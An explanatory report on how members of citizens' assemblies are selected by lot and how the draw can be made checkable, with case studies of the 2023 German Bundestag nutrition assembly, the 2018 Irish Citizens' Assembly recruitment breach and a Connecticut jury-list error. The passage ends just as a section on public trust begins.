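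This method needs only one honest participant to produce a random seed. Suppose three people each contribute one digit, and the seed is the last digit of the sum. If two of them conspire to submit 7 and 2, and the third rolls a fair ten-sided die, all ten results remain equally likely. This works only if the conspirators choose their digits without knowing the third, which is the purpose of the envelopes. For a panel on a disputed subject, the opposing sides could each contribute a digit, and neither would have to trust the other or the organiser.

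*A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* replaces the envelopes with signed hashes. Each participant publishes a hash of their number and reveals the number later. The last person to reveal can work out the result first and may refuse to go on. If the others continue without the missing number, that person has in effect chosen between two draws, which raises a 5% chance of getting the outcome they want to almost 10%. *Practical and Verifiable Electronic Sortition* (2020) addresses this with a slow calculation. Each person who registers submits a string of characters, and the server combines the strings in a calculation designed to take longer than the registration period, so nobody can learn how their own string will affect the result in time to change it. Once the calculation is finished, anyone can check the result quickly.

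A randomness beacon is less work for the organiser. It is a public service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times, so the organiser only has to name a future time. If a single institution runs the beacon, the public has to trust it not to choose the numbers or look at them early. Decentralised beacons such as drand divide the job among several operators so that no single one controls the output.

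Appearance matters as well as convenience and security. Cordero, who worked on early election audits, found that some officials were wary of dice because of the association with gambling, and that simpler methods were chosen over technically better ones because of how they would look to the public.

### Drawing from a numbered list of panels

Few people can rerun a selection program. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) describes a draw designed so that observers could check it without thinking hard about probability. The organiser prepares 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and publishes each panel's members, identified by code numbers instead of names. Lottery machines then pick the three digits of the winning panel in public. A volunteer who appears on 250 of the 1,000 panels has a 25% chance of selection, and can verify this by counting.

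The idea came from practitioners, who used it in Michigan in 2020 to select a panel on Covid-19 policy. The lecture slides *Sortition* (Procaccia, 2025) also list two panels from 2023, one in Colorado on childcare and one for the German Bundestag on nutrition.

An algorithm such as leximin can give a panel any probability, but a list of 1,000 panels allows only multiples of 0.1%. Suppose a volunteer appears on ten panels that should each have a probability of 0.04%, for a total chance of 0.4%. Leaving all ten off the list would reduce that chance to zero, while listing each once would raise it to 1%. Flanigan and colleagues asked whether an organiser can round the probabilities of many panels together so that the errors largely cancel out for every volunteer.

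They proved that this is possible within limits. For a panel of *k* people and a list of *m* panels, there is always a list on which nobody's chance differs from its target by more than

*k*/*m*

With a panel of 40 and a list of 1,000, the largest possible error is 4 percentage points. Adding a fourth digit to the draw gives 10,000 panels and cuts it to 0.4 points. A different bound is better when many volunteers have the same characteristics. If the pool contains *C* different combinations of characteristics, the error need be no larger than an amount proportional to

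√(*C* log *C*)/*m*

This was the tighter bound in 10 of the 11 real pools studied. In some cases, every list of *m* panels gives somebody an error proportional to at least √*k*/*m*, whatever the rounding method.

On real data the losses were much smaller than these bounds. The researchers made lists of 1,000 panels for the 11 pools, which came from seven organisations, and compared the lowest chance in each pool before and after rounding:

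| | Largest fall in the lowest chance, across 11 pools |
|---|---|
| Slow method that searches for the best list | 0.21 percentage points |
| Quick method with random rounding | 0.66 points |
| Quick method based on the *k*/*m* proof | 0.91 points |
| Fall permitted by the tightest bound | 5.38 points |

The 0.21-point fall occurred in the 1,727-person pool from the national British panel, where the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a 2.6% chance under leximin. The theory alone could not rule out a drop to zero. Using a numbered list therefore seems to reduce that volunteer's chance only negligibly, even with more volunteers than panels on the list.

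The *k*/*m* bound does not cover maximum entropy, where the list is a random sample of panels. De Azevedo and Gölz's bound for that case shrinks only with the square root of the list's length, so listing ten times as many panels reduces it by a factor of about three instead of ten.

Once the list is public, the organiser can no longer redraw in secret, but could still have built the list to favour certain people. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that onlookers can see everyone's chances but cannot tell whether those chances are as fair as possible. In the earlier example of ten volunteers, both non-graduates must be on every panel in the list. An observer who sees only code numbers would see that two people were certain to be chosen, but could not tell whether the quotas required it or the two were friends of the organiser. To find out, the observer would need to know the volunteers' characteristics.

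### Checking without exposing the volunteers

Organisers usually cannot publish those characteristics with names attached, and removing the names is not enough to protect privacy. According to Procaccia's slides, Climate Assembly UK sorted its 1,727 volunteers by gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural home and concern about climate change. The categories on the slides make 6,912 possible combinations, and many volunteers must have been the only person with theirs. If the list had been published without names, a colleague who knew that someone had volunteered, and knew the six more visible characteristics, could often have looked up that person's opinion on climate change.

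A pseudonymous list can therefore contain only code numbers, which lets people work out their chances of selection but not check the quotas. It can also include people's characteristics, but this risks exposing who they are. Publishing broader categories would reduce that risk, but outsiders could no longer rerun the selection exactly. The public lotteries publish only code numbers, the one privacy method here with a clear record of use in citizens' panels.

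*Practical and Verifiable Electronic Sortition* describes a system that lets volunteers check that their own entries are in the pool. The server sends a signed receipt to everyone who registers, then publishes a single hash that covers all the entries. It computes this hash by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. A volunteer in a pool of 1,727 would need only 11 other hashes to do the check, and would learn nobody else's details. Anyone left out could prove it with their receipt.

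Letting volunteers check for their own entries works well against large-scale removals, even if few people check. If an organiser deletes 30 volunteers and each has a 10% chance of checking, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the organiser deletes only one person, the probability is 10%. Individual checking cannot reveal invented volunteers, because every real volunteer will still find their own entry.

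An independent auditor can look for invented volunteers by examining the private files. The auditor can confirm that the pool matches the published hash, contact a random sample of volunteers, rerun the program and report the result without releasing any names. The public then has to trust the auditor, though that would be easier if rival interests chose several auditors. The oversight groups that DemocracyNext recommends for assemblies could do this work, but besides attending the draw they would need access to the files and someone who could run the software.

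Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement that depends on secret information without revealing that information (UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation, 2023). An organiser could prove, for example, that the private pool file matches the published hash and that all 1,000 panels on the list meet the quotas. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes a related use in airport security, in which officers search everyone on a secret list and a random 5% of other travellers. A traveller could confirm that their selection followed the rule without learning whether they were on the list or chosen at random.

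No citizens' panel appears to have used zero-knowledge proofs. Quota counts are simple to prove, but proving that a list is as fair as possible would be much harder. A proof also covers only what is in the file, so it would not reveal that a volunteer had lied or did not exist. Most people would have to take an expert's word that the proof was valid, much as they would an auditor's.

For most panels, a public lottery with code numbers and an auditor who can see the characteristics is probably the best combination. The public still has to trust someone, but only about the parts they cannot see.

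### Checking each stage of the selection

The draw is only one of the places where an organiser can cheat:

| Stage | Possible abuse | Evidence that would expose it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Using a list that leaves out certain areas or groups | The list's source and date, with totals by area and age to compare with the census | Anyone for the totals, an auditor for individual records |
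| Invitation | Adding favoured people or skipping others | A hash of the frame, a public seed and the mailing records | An auditor with access to the frame |
| Eligibility | Rejecting unwelcome volunteers or admitting people who had no invitation | Published criteria, signed receipts and a log of rejections with reasons | Volunteers for their own case, an auditor for the rest |
| Quotas | Changing categories or targets after seeing who volunteered | Quotas and their statistical sources, published before registration opens | Anyone |
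| Draw | Redrawing in secret or stacking the list of panels | A hash of the pool, the program, the numbered list and a public seed or lottery | Anyone for the chances, an auditor for the quotas and fairness |
| Replacement | Filling empty seats by hand | A replacement rule published before the draw, with a log of withdrawals and offers | Alternates who were passed over, an auditor for the full log |

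Replacing someone who drops out is harder for a citizens' panel than for the IETF, which takes the next name in the sequence. If a young woman from the north drops out, the next person might be an older man from the south, and the panel would miss several quotas. The organiser therefore needs a replacement rule that takes the quotas into account. The organiser can make the rule checkable by fixing it in advance and using the original seed to settle ties.

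Invitations are a particularly weak point because planting a few people there is easy to hide and very effective. Suppose an organiser sends 20,000 letters at random and 4% of recipients volunteer, which gives 800 volunteers. The organiser also sends letters to 50 allies, who all accept. The extra letters are only 0.25% of the mailing, too few to show up in totals by region or age. The allies make up 6% of the resulting pool of 850. If they have the same average chance as everyone else, they will get about nine seats on a panel of 160, even if the final lottery is honest and broadcast live. They could get more by claiming characteristics that are scarce among the volunteers.

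An auditor could catch this only if the organiser committed to the frame before choosing whom to invite, and used a public seed for that choice as well. The auditor could then rerun the selection and match every volunteer to an invitation. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes replacing the private register with anonymous digital tokens, which people would receive, one each, at periodic in-person events. The organiser would publish the list of tokens and use a beacon such as drand to pick which holders to invite. Anybody could verify the choice, but only people who had attended an event could be invited.

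## How did the German Bundestag run a checkable draw in 2023?

In 2023 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, convened its first citizens' assembly, on nutrition and the state's role in what people eat. The organisers used a randomness beacon to choose the places to invite people from, and a public lottery over numbered panels to choose the members. The Bundestag's account of the selection, *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023), asserts that the public could check the beacon draw and that the organisers provably could not influence it. The evidence for this is incomplete. The public lottery was easier to check, but outsiders could examine little of other steps, including the replacement of dropouts.

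### Giving every resident the same chance of a letter

Germany has no central population register. Each of its roughly 10,800 municipalities keeps its own, and organisers must request addresses from each one separately. The Bundestag's staff and two contractors, the nexus Institute and the Sortition Foundation, therefore first drew a sample of municipalities.

The organisers grouped the municipalities by federal state and by size (under 20,000 residents, 20,000 to 100,000, and over 100,000), then divided 80 places among the groups in proportion to population. They gave one place to each group that was too small to qualify for any. Berlin was due four places and Hamburg two, but each is a single municipality and could fill only one. The final total was 84 places.

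Within each group, a program drew municipalities with probability proportional to population, so a town of 10,000 had ten times the chance of a village of 1,000. To compensate, the organisers planned to send the same number of letters to each municipality drawn from a group, whatever its size. Suppose a group has *P* residents, and the program draws *m* of its municipalities, which get *L* letters each. Someone in a municipality of *p* people then gets a letter with probability

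(*m* × *p*/*P*) × (*L*/*p*) = *mL*/*P*

The size of the municipality cancels out. The small municipalities of Rhineland-Palatinate, for example, have 2.71 million residents between them, and the group had three places with 217 letters each. The program drew these three:

| Municipality | Residents | Chance of being drawn | Chance of a letter if drawn | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wawern | 280 | 0.031% | 77.5% | 0.024% |
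| Zerf | 1,593 | 0.176% | 13.6% | 0.024% |
| Bad Hönningen | 5,974 | 0.661% | 3.6% | 0.024% |

The organisers set *L* separately for each group, so that the group's share of the letters matched its share of the national population. Berlin got 884 letters and Potsdam 44, but residents of both cities had the same chance of being sent one, about 1 in 4,200.

The chances were not quite as equal as the Bundestag says. Only people aged 16 or over could take part, but the calculation used the whole population, which slightly favoured adults in places with many children. Very small villages also had fewer residents than the number of letters allotted to them. In a Rhineland-Palatinate village of 100, even writing to everybody would have given each resident less than half the usual chance. This second flaw affects few people, since only about one German in a thousand lives in a municipality with fewer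 than 200 residents.

Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) offer a way to fix this in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*. They looked for a draw that sends exactly 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities, gives everyone an equal chance and never needs more addresses from a municipality than it will release. Many municipalities are reluctant to release more than about 10% of their residents' addresses for privacy reasons. Practitioners suggested limits of half the residents in places with under 500 people, a tenth in places with over 2,500, and 250 letters in between. The 2023 plan exceeded these limits in three of its 84 municipalities (Wawern, Kotzen and Jerxheim).

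Finding the smallest workable number of municipalities is NP-hard, but Gölz and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can get within one of the minimum. They also tested three more practical methods on the data from the nutrition assembly, and all three worked with 80 municipalities. One of them, Buckets, sorts a group's municipalities by size into as many buckets as the group has places, then draws one municipality from each bucket with probability proportional to population. All the municipalities in a bucket would get the same number of letters, so each knows in advance how many addresses it might have to supply. But the smallest municipality in a bucket limits the number of letters for the rest, which caused problems in 5 of the 42 groups. In 35 groups, a second method came almost exactly as close to the targets for letters per municipality as the researchers wanted, but its draws are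 hard to explain. Buckets seems the better choice when outsiders should be able to follow the draw.

### Could outsiders repeat the beacon draw?

The random number came from a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds and is run by NIST, the US standards agency. At about 2 pm on 25 April 2023, the Bundestag's administration set the draw for 4 pm that day and told the group of MPs preparing the assembly.

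Every party in parliament had a member in this group, according to *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation* (Sack, Freier and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation that the Bundestag commissioned from the University of Wuppertal and the polling company Verian. The witnesses therefore included members of the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD, which both declined to support the assembly when parliament voted to set it up two weeks later. Both parties would have had good reason to complain if the time had changed.

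An outsider who wanted to repeat the draw could download the official list of municipalities and look up the beacon's number in NIST's archive, but would also need the program. The Bundestag names two software packages that it used, but does not print the Sortition Foundation's code, the package versions or the beacon's number. Without the code, an outsider cannot tell how the organisers turned 512 bits into a seed, or in what order the program read the municipalities. Unless the foundation released the code elsewhere, nobody outside could confirm that the 4 pm number produces these 84 places.

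The MPs knew when the draw would happen, but the Bundestag's account also doesn't show that the organisers had deposited the program with anyone beforehand. There is no sign that anyone changed it after seeing the number, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by choosing Wawern over the next village. Still, publishing a hash of the program before 4 pm would have ruled that out.

### From 84 municipalities to 19,327 letters

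Local registration offices then picked residents at random from their own registers. None of the official documents mentions a public seed for these samples. Sack and colleagues report that only 73 of the 84 municipalities replied, so the organisers approached others. Some offices took two months to send their data, fees ranged from €60 to €250, and officials disagreed about whether the law allowed them to release addresses for this purpose.

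To prepare for refusals, the organisers used the same beacon number to draw a reserve municipality for each state and size class. However, the Bundestag lists only the original 84 municipalities, so readers cannot tell whether the replacements were the reserves drawn with that number.

These replacements probably explain a discrepancy in the official figures. The Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten* (2024), the assembly's final report, gives the number of municipalities as 84 in its text and 82 in a diagram. The news report *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) also gives 82. Most likely the program drew 84 municipalities and 82 eventually supplied addresses, which would mean that nine replacements stood in for eleven municipalities that never replied, though no document states this outright. That would also explain most of the gap between the 20,000 letters planned and the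 19,327 sent, since two average municipalities would have received about 480 of the missing 673.

Sack and colleagues found no evidence that the missing municipalities had biased the sample, but they add that confirming this would require comparing those municipalities with the others. A dishonest local office could have added a few names, but a typical office handled only about 1% of the letters. The contractors who merged the lists were better placed to add people, and the documents mention no audit of the final mailing list against each office's records.

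### Six quotas, including one on diet

By the deadline 2,220 people had volunteered. That was 11.5% of those invited, more than twice the 5% that the organisers expected. The quotas covered federal state, size of municipality, age, gender, education and diet. Education was badly skewed among the volunteers:

| Highest education | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary or less | 70 | 33 | 47% |
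| Upper secondary or vocational | 562 | 85 | 15% |
| Tertiary | 1,588 | 42 | 2.6% |

If the letters reached these groups in proportion to their numbers, about 31% of the most educated recipients volunteered, compared with less than 2% of the least educated.

The diet quota was meant to balance attitudes to the topic, because the organisers expected vegetarians and vegans to volunteer in disproportionate numbers. A government survey had found that 10% of the population was vegetarian and 2% vegan, so the plan gave them 19 of the 160 seats. The panel drawn in July had 16 vegetarians and 4 vegans.

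Diet was a reasonable stand-in for opinion. When Sack and colleagues surveyed the public in late 2023, 77% of vegetarians and vegans wanted the state to play an active part in nutrition, compared with 54% of meat eaters. Diet also has a known population figure that a draw can aim to match, which many opinion questions lack.

Volunteers reported their own diet and education, and the documents mention no checks on the answers. The registers could confirm an address or that someone was at least 16, but not whether they ate meat or had a degree. A graduate who claimed to have left school early would have raised their average chance of a seat from 2.6% to about 46%.

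### Number 187

The organisers used the leximin algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues to create 1,000 panels of 160 people, numbered 000 to 999. The Bundestag planned to send each volunteer, a few days before the lottery, the numbers of the panels that included them. The average volunteer was on 72 panels and so had a 7.2% chance of selection. Volunteers with the least education were on about 470 panels on average, and those with tertiary education on about 26. On 21 July 2023 Bärbel Bas, the president of the Bundestag, drew number 187 in public. Volunteers watching the draw could check their lists for 187 and see immediately whether they had been selected.

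These personal lists made it risky to tamper with the result. If an organiser had swapped someone out of panel 187 after the draw, that person would have had a list with 187 on it. But the Bundestag's account does not mention a public table of all the panels, even one with code numbers instead of names. If none was published, outsiders could confirm that the lottery was random but not that everyone's chances were as the organisers described.

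### A quarter of the panel came from the waiting list

Between the lottery and the first meeting on 29 September, 39 of the 160 members withdrew. The organisers contacted 70 people on the waiting list and 36 accepted, bringing the panel to 157. Nearly a quarter of the final panel had not won a seat in the public lottery. Sack and colleagues explain that the organisers tried to preserve the panel's overall balance without matching each person who left, but do not mention a public draw for these seats.

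According to the Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten*, the replacements did not change the panel's composition on the quota criteria. The evaluation contradicts this:

| Highest education | Quota | Panel at the start (157) | Last weekend (111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary or less | 21% | 23% | 23% |
| Upper secondary or vocational | 53% | 61% | 62% |
| Tertiary | 26% | 16% | 14% |

Rhineland-Palatinate should have had eight members but had about two. Sack and colleagues suspect that the organisers often replaced highly educated people with less educated ones, even though some 1,500 volunteers with tertiary education had not been selected in July. For replacement to explain the whole education gap, at least 17 of the 39 people who withdrew must have had tertiary education, a high number for a group with about a quarter of the seats. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without a log of withdrawals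 and offers.

The number of people who stayed for the whole weekend then fell from 146 at the first meeting to 132 at the second and 111 at the third, and 113 voted on the final recommendations in January 2024. Turnout was low at the end mainly because of illness and a rail strike, and absent members could not vote online. The table suggests that these absences changed the educational balance much less than whatever happened before the first meeting did.

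The panel differed more from the public on traits that had no quota. About 10% of the members who answered the evaluators' survey had a migration background, compared with roughly 30% of the population. Only 16% tended to distrust other people, compared with 43% of the public. Members also leaned left, with 29% placing themselves on the left and 10% on the right, compared with 20% and 16% of the public. Only 94 members answered that question, so the size of the political gap is uncertain, but the diet quota clearly did not make the panel's attitudes typical of the public.

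### How politicians, the media and the public reacted

When parliament debated the results in March 2024, some MPs objected to choosing people by lot at all, because they thought it gradually weakened parliament. The AfD alleged that hand-picked moderators with ties to the Greens had manipulated the discussions. Sack and colleagues report that the party could not give specifics when asked, and that their surveys and interviews with panel members contradicted the charge. A checkable lottery could not have answered this charge, because it was about the people who ran the meetings.

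National media coverage began with the July lottery. Reports were mostly neutral and explained the format, though some commentators were sceptical about the assembly's link to parliament.

In late 2023, 61% of those surveyed had never heard of the assembly. Among those who had, only 9% mentioned its random or representative make-up when asked what they remembered, which is between 3% and 4% of everyone surveyed. Even so, 70% of the full sample thought the assembly reflected a wide range of views and 58% thought it was neutral. Few of them can have based these views on the beacon or the numbered panels. Sack and colleagues interpret the views as advance trust in the format and in the politicians who were supposed to run it properly.

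## What happens when a selection is found to be faulty?

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose recommendations led to the referendum on abortion, also had trouble replacing members who left. A recruiter had found seven of the members at its January 2018 meeting through friends and family instead of by calling at randomly chosen houses. They had no part in the abortion recommendations, which the assembly had voted on nine months earlier. But the news came out three months before the referendum, and opponents of abortion used it to attack the whole process.

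### How the seven got in

The assembly had 99 citizens and a chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, and considered five topics in turn. It hired RED C, an Irish polling company, to find the citizens. RED C sent no letters. Under the method the Citizens' Assembly published, the company divided the country into 15 areas and took every *n*th district from the census list for each area. An interviewer then went to each selected district with quotas for gender, age and social class, picked a starting address at random and called at every *n*th house. If several people were at home, a random procedure decided which one to ask. Interviewers were not allowed to recruit in any other way.

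RED C's call centre then rang the recruits to check. The *Validation Questionnaire*, which RED C wrote for the first recruits in 2016, begins with a question about how the company first approached them. Of the five possible answers, the call could continue only if the recruit said an interviewer had visited them at home. If they said the interviewer had telephoned, or that a friend or relative had recommended them, the caller had to stop and notify the office immediately.

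The assembly ran for 18 months, although members had signed up for 12, and it replaced 53 people. Of those, 20 had never attended a meeting, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members*. RED C had recruited 99 substitutes in 2016 but still had to recruit more as vacancies arose. In December 2017 the assembly needed 13 new members for a meeting in mid-January. Because the search was late and complicated, the assembly agreed to pay the recruiters more, RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reports. Three recruiters found six people by the agreed method. A fourth found the other seven, who came from Dublin, Cork, Wexford and Louth.

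This recruiter had asked family and friends whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria, then interviewed those people by phone, according to a passage from RED C's audit quoted by Newstalk. So the seven may well have matched their quotas, in which case a check of the panel's ages and occupations would have shown nothing wrong. Nothing suggests that the recruiter wanted to influence a vote. Finding seven strangers at home over Christmas is hard, so convenience would be enough to explain the recruiter's choice.

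The validation calls should have caught all seven. Neither the assembly's statement on the breach nor the account in its final report explains why they did not.

### What the chair decided

The assembly's own staff discovered the problem after the January meeting, through a random check of how members had been recruited. Laffoy then asked RED C to audit all its recruitment since 2016. RED C concluded that this was an isolated incident. On 21 February the Citizens' Assembly announced the breach and published the audit in full. It removed the seven members and left their seats empty for the final meeting. RED C suspended the recruiter, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited*.

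That left the votes. The January meeting was about how Ireland should run referendums, and 84 members had voted by secret ballot, so nobody could pick out the seven invalid ballots. The Citizens' Assembly (2018) records in its final report that Laffoy set aside every result with a margin of less than 14 votes. There were four:

| Question | Result | If the seven backed the winner and their votes are removed | If seven other people had voted the opposite way |
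|---|---|---|---|
| Most referendums to hold at once | Two 35, three 34, no limit 15 | 28–34 | 28–41 |
| Counting votes when there are more than two options | Ranked voting 44, most votes wins 40 | 37–40 | 37–47 |
| Early voting | For 45, against 36 | 38–36 | 38–43 |
| Voting over several days | Against 41, for 40 | 34–40 | 34–47 |

The last two columns compare the top two options. Removing seven votes could not have reversed the result on early voting. But the recruiter had also deprived seven unknown people of their seats, and they might have voted the other way. Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two, so the correct, stricter threshold was 14. No other result that weekend had a margin below 29.

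Laffoy chose the threshold after she knew the results. Nobody seems to have minded, because the subject was dry and the rule was cautious. If companies stood to lose money, the losing side could accuse a chair of picking a threshold to protect the preferred result. It would be safer to publish a rule for invalid members before the first vote.

The arithmetic also covers only the votes. Members talked in groups of six or seven at 14 tables, so the seven could have sat at up to half the tables, and members changed the wording of some questions before voting. The assembly did not repeat the meeting, according to The Journal's *Seven people who took part in the last Citizens' Assembly*. That seems reasonable, given the comfortable margins on everything else.

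The announcement correcting the record contained an awkward mistake of its own. It reported a 51% majority in favour of voting over several days, whereas the final report records a vote of 41 to 40 against it. The error had no consequences because that result no longer counted.

### How opponents used the breach

The Pro Life Campaign, which opposed lifting the constitutional ban on abortion, called for a full and immediate audit on the day of the announcement. Its spokesperson Ruth Cullen said the breach brought the whole assembly into serious disrepute. The Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* reports that she also claimed RED C had recruited an abortion-rights activist in 2016 despite guidelines against it. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018) says the campaign wanted the audit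 to be independent. Another spokesperson, Cora Sherlock, saw a "question mark" over the assembly, the parliamentary committee that had considered its recommendations, and whether the government could hold a referendum at all. SPUC, an anti-abortion group, also criticised the assembly in *"Unrepresentative sham" of a Citizen's Assembly throws abortion referendum into dispute*.

The argument reached the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, the next day. The Journal's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* describes a shouting match in which Mattie McGrath called the process a "stitch-up". Eamon Scanlon wanted to postpone the referendum and audit all 18 months of recruitment. Louise O'Reilly replied that the breach had nothing to do with abortion. The health minister, Simon Harris, agreed with her but wrongly told the Dáil that the error had affected a discussion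 on climate change.

O'Reilly was right about the seven themselves. They attended only the January meeting, and anyone could confirm from the assembly's published lists of members for each meeting that they were not there for the abortion votes. It was harder to establish whether RED C had recruited earlier members in the same way. Its audit found that it had not, but RED C was investigating its own work, with its reputation at stake, and its checks had just missed seven people out of 13.

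An independent examiner could have quickly produced much better evidence. Only 152 people served on the assembly, so an examiner with access to RED C's files could have asked each of them how they were recruited and compared their answers with the interviewers' records. This would have tested the suspicion that other members were friends of friends.

It would not have shown that the selection was random. Interviewers picked their own starting addresses, so a dishonest one could have started next door to a friend and recorded the visit as a chance call. To rule that out, someone would have had to draw the addresses beforehand from a public seed and keep the list where RED C could not change it.

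Some of the complaints would have applied even if RED C had made no mistakes. The Save the 8th campaign objected that the assembly's findings could have a margin of error of up to 10%, which is about right for a random sample of 99 people. Scanlon wanted two members from every county, which would have required a different design. Someone who believes the whole process is rigged may well distrust the independent examiner too. An outside audit would probably have satisfied people who were unsure and deprived the campaigners of a fair criticism, without changing many campaigners' minds.

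The breach had no visible effect on the referendum. The government kept to its plan for a vote in May, and the proposal passed, as politicalreform.ie's *what happens after a citizens assembly* (2018) records. With 66% in favour, the breach is very unlikely to have decided the result, though it may have swayed some voters. Harris could answer critics of the assembly by saying that everyone would soon have a vote. Defenders of a panel that advises a ministry or a company directly cannot give that answer.

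### The jury list that left out Hartford

Critics in Ireland could demand an independent audit, but they depended on the assembly or the government to order one. A defendant in an American court can challenge the selection of a jury directly. In *United States v. Osorio* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled on Luis Colon Osorio's request to dismiss his indictment because of how the court had selected his grand jury, the group of citizens who decide whether to bring charges.

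The court's pool of potential jurors left out everyone who lived in Hartford or New Britain. The two cities were home to 63% of the area's voting-age Black residents and 68% of its voting-age Hispanic residents, according to *United States v. Jackman* (1995), a later Second Circuit appeal over the same fault. The district court ruled in Osorio's case that the procedure violated the Sixth Amendment, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2020). The amendment requires courts to draw juries from a fair cross-section of the community.

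At the time of the ruling, nobody could explain why the names were missing. According to the court managers' association NACM, the cause in Hartford was later found to be a formatting error that made the computer read the "d" in "Hartford" as "deceased". The court had therefore sent no jury questionnaires to anyone in the city.

The missing cities were evidence enough, so Osorio did not need to know about the "d" or show that anyone had meant to exclude Hartford. A count of potential jurors by town would have exposed the fault. The same count would have been useless in Ireland, where seven people of plausible ages from plausible places had taken the seats of seven others. To find them, someone had to ask individual members how they had joined. A convener therefore needs both kinds of check, and publishing totals by area is much cheaper than questioning members.

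The cases also differ in who could force a remedy. Laffoy disclosed the Irish breach promptly and dealt with it sensibly, but she did so by choice. In Connecticut, a person with a strong interest in finding a fault could take the evidence to a judge, who could rule the selection unlawful. Three years after the ruling, Gary Jackman was still challenging the effects of the same exclusion, and the legislature's summary lists his case too among those in which a court found a violation. People affected by a citizens' panel usually have no comparable right. Conveners could partly provide one by appointing an outside examiner in advance, with access to the records and the power to order a redraw.

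### Choosing replacements before anyone leaves

In her final report, Laffoy recommended that companies bidding to recruit a future assembly be required to explain how they would check their recruits, and that each recruit sign the questionnaire at the first interview. She also suggested limiting members' service to six months, because the long commitment had contributed to the turnover. The next Citizens' Assembly hired a different company, Amárach Research, in 2019.

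An organiser can also leave seats empty. Laffoy did this late in the abortion discussions, when four members left and a newcomer would have missed most of the evidence, so the assembly held its final meeting on abortion with 95 members. This avoids suspicion about the replacements, but it makes the panel less representative if some groups leave more often than others. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, indigenous people and those with the least education or less permanent housing were especially likely to drop out.

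Some organisers prepare for dropouts by selecting a second panel and paying its members to attend the first day. Others add seats for groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use records from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas.

Suppose a panel has 20 younger members, who each have a 20% chance of dropping out, and 20 older members, who each have a 5% chance. The organiser can afford five alternates, and each can only replace someone from their own age group:

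| Younger alternates | Older alternates | Average number of seats left unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.33 |

The best choice is four younger alternates and one older one. Real panels are harder because the quotas overlap and even a 40-member panel has about a trillion possible combinations of dropouts. The program simulates a manageable number of cases, flipping a weighted coin for each member to decide whether they leave. It then searches for the set of alternates that does best on average across the simulations. The number of simulations needed for a good answer grows only in proportion to *a* log *n*, where *a* is the number of alternates and *n* is the number of volunteers to choose them from.

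The program can measure success in two ways. It can ask whether the repaired panel meets every quota, or it can add up how far the panel misses each one:

deviation = sum over all groups of (seats short or over) ÷ (maximum quota)

The simple pass-or-fail measure is dangerous when the estimated dropout rates are wrong. Suppose members of one group never leave and members of another occasionally do. If the organiser swaps the two rates, the program may choose every alternate from the group that never needs one. The added-up measure limits the damage. If every estimated chance is within γ of the truth, the error adds at most about 2γ*G* to the average deviation, where *G* is the number of groups with quotas. This guarantee is still weak. With 25 groups and estimates that are off by 10 percentage points, it allows an extra deviation of 5, which is equivalent to five groups missing from the panel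 altogether.

On data from real assemblies, the method produced more representative panels than the usual approaches, used fewer alternates, and coped better with wrong estimates. The researchers caution that their dropout data were poorly suited to the task.

A drawback is that the program is designed to find the best set of alternates, not to give volunteers equal chances. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* reports that the program often makes some volunteers certain to be picked. This would give people a reason to lie about their characteristics, as leximin can.

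*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* uses no alternates and selects a panel that should still be balanced after some members leave. The organiser sets a minimum and maximum chance of selection. The algorithm plays a game against an imaginary opponent who decides which members drop out. In each round, the algorithm adjusts everybody's chances within these limits, and the opponent responds with the most damaging pattern of dropouts that roughly fits the dropout estimates. The algorithm averages the chances over many rounds and uses them to draw a panel at random. The opponent may make people drop out together, which is realistic because events like the rail strike during the German assembly's last weekend affect many members at once. By contrast, Assos and colleagues assume that members leave independently.

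In tests on real data, this protection made panels less representative, roughly in proportion to how much it narrowed the permitted range of chances. Preparing for a very destructive opponent also tended to do more harm than preparing for one who was too mild. An organiser with decent records from similar panels should therefore add only a modest safety margin.

Both methods are designed for people who drop out around the first day. Over 18 months the alternates would start to leave too, as the Irish substitutes may have done. A panel that lasts that long needs a large pool of volunteers and a rule for drawing replacements from it. The German organisers had some 2,000 unselected volunteers on file, so a program could have chosen replacements in seconds. When RED C needed new recruits, it had to send out interviewers to find them.

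Choosing alternates in advance also makes replacements easier to check. The organiser can publish the alternates' code numbers before the first meeting, and an auditor can match every newcomer to that list. If the Irish assembly had used such a list to fill its January seats, an auditor could have identified the seven people who were not on it before they voted.

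## Do people trust a panel more because of how it was selected?

A selection that auditors can check makes faults like the Irish one easier to catch, but there is only partial evidence on whether it also makes people trust the panel more. Researchers mainly study this through survey experiments, in which people read different descriptions of a panel and then rate it. They have tested the effects of having a panel at all, choosing its members at random, and having it resemble the public. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of learning that outsiders can check the selection.

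### Having a panel at all

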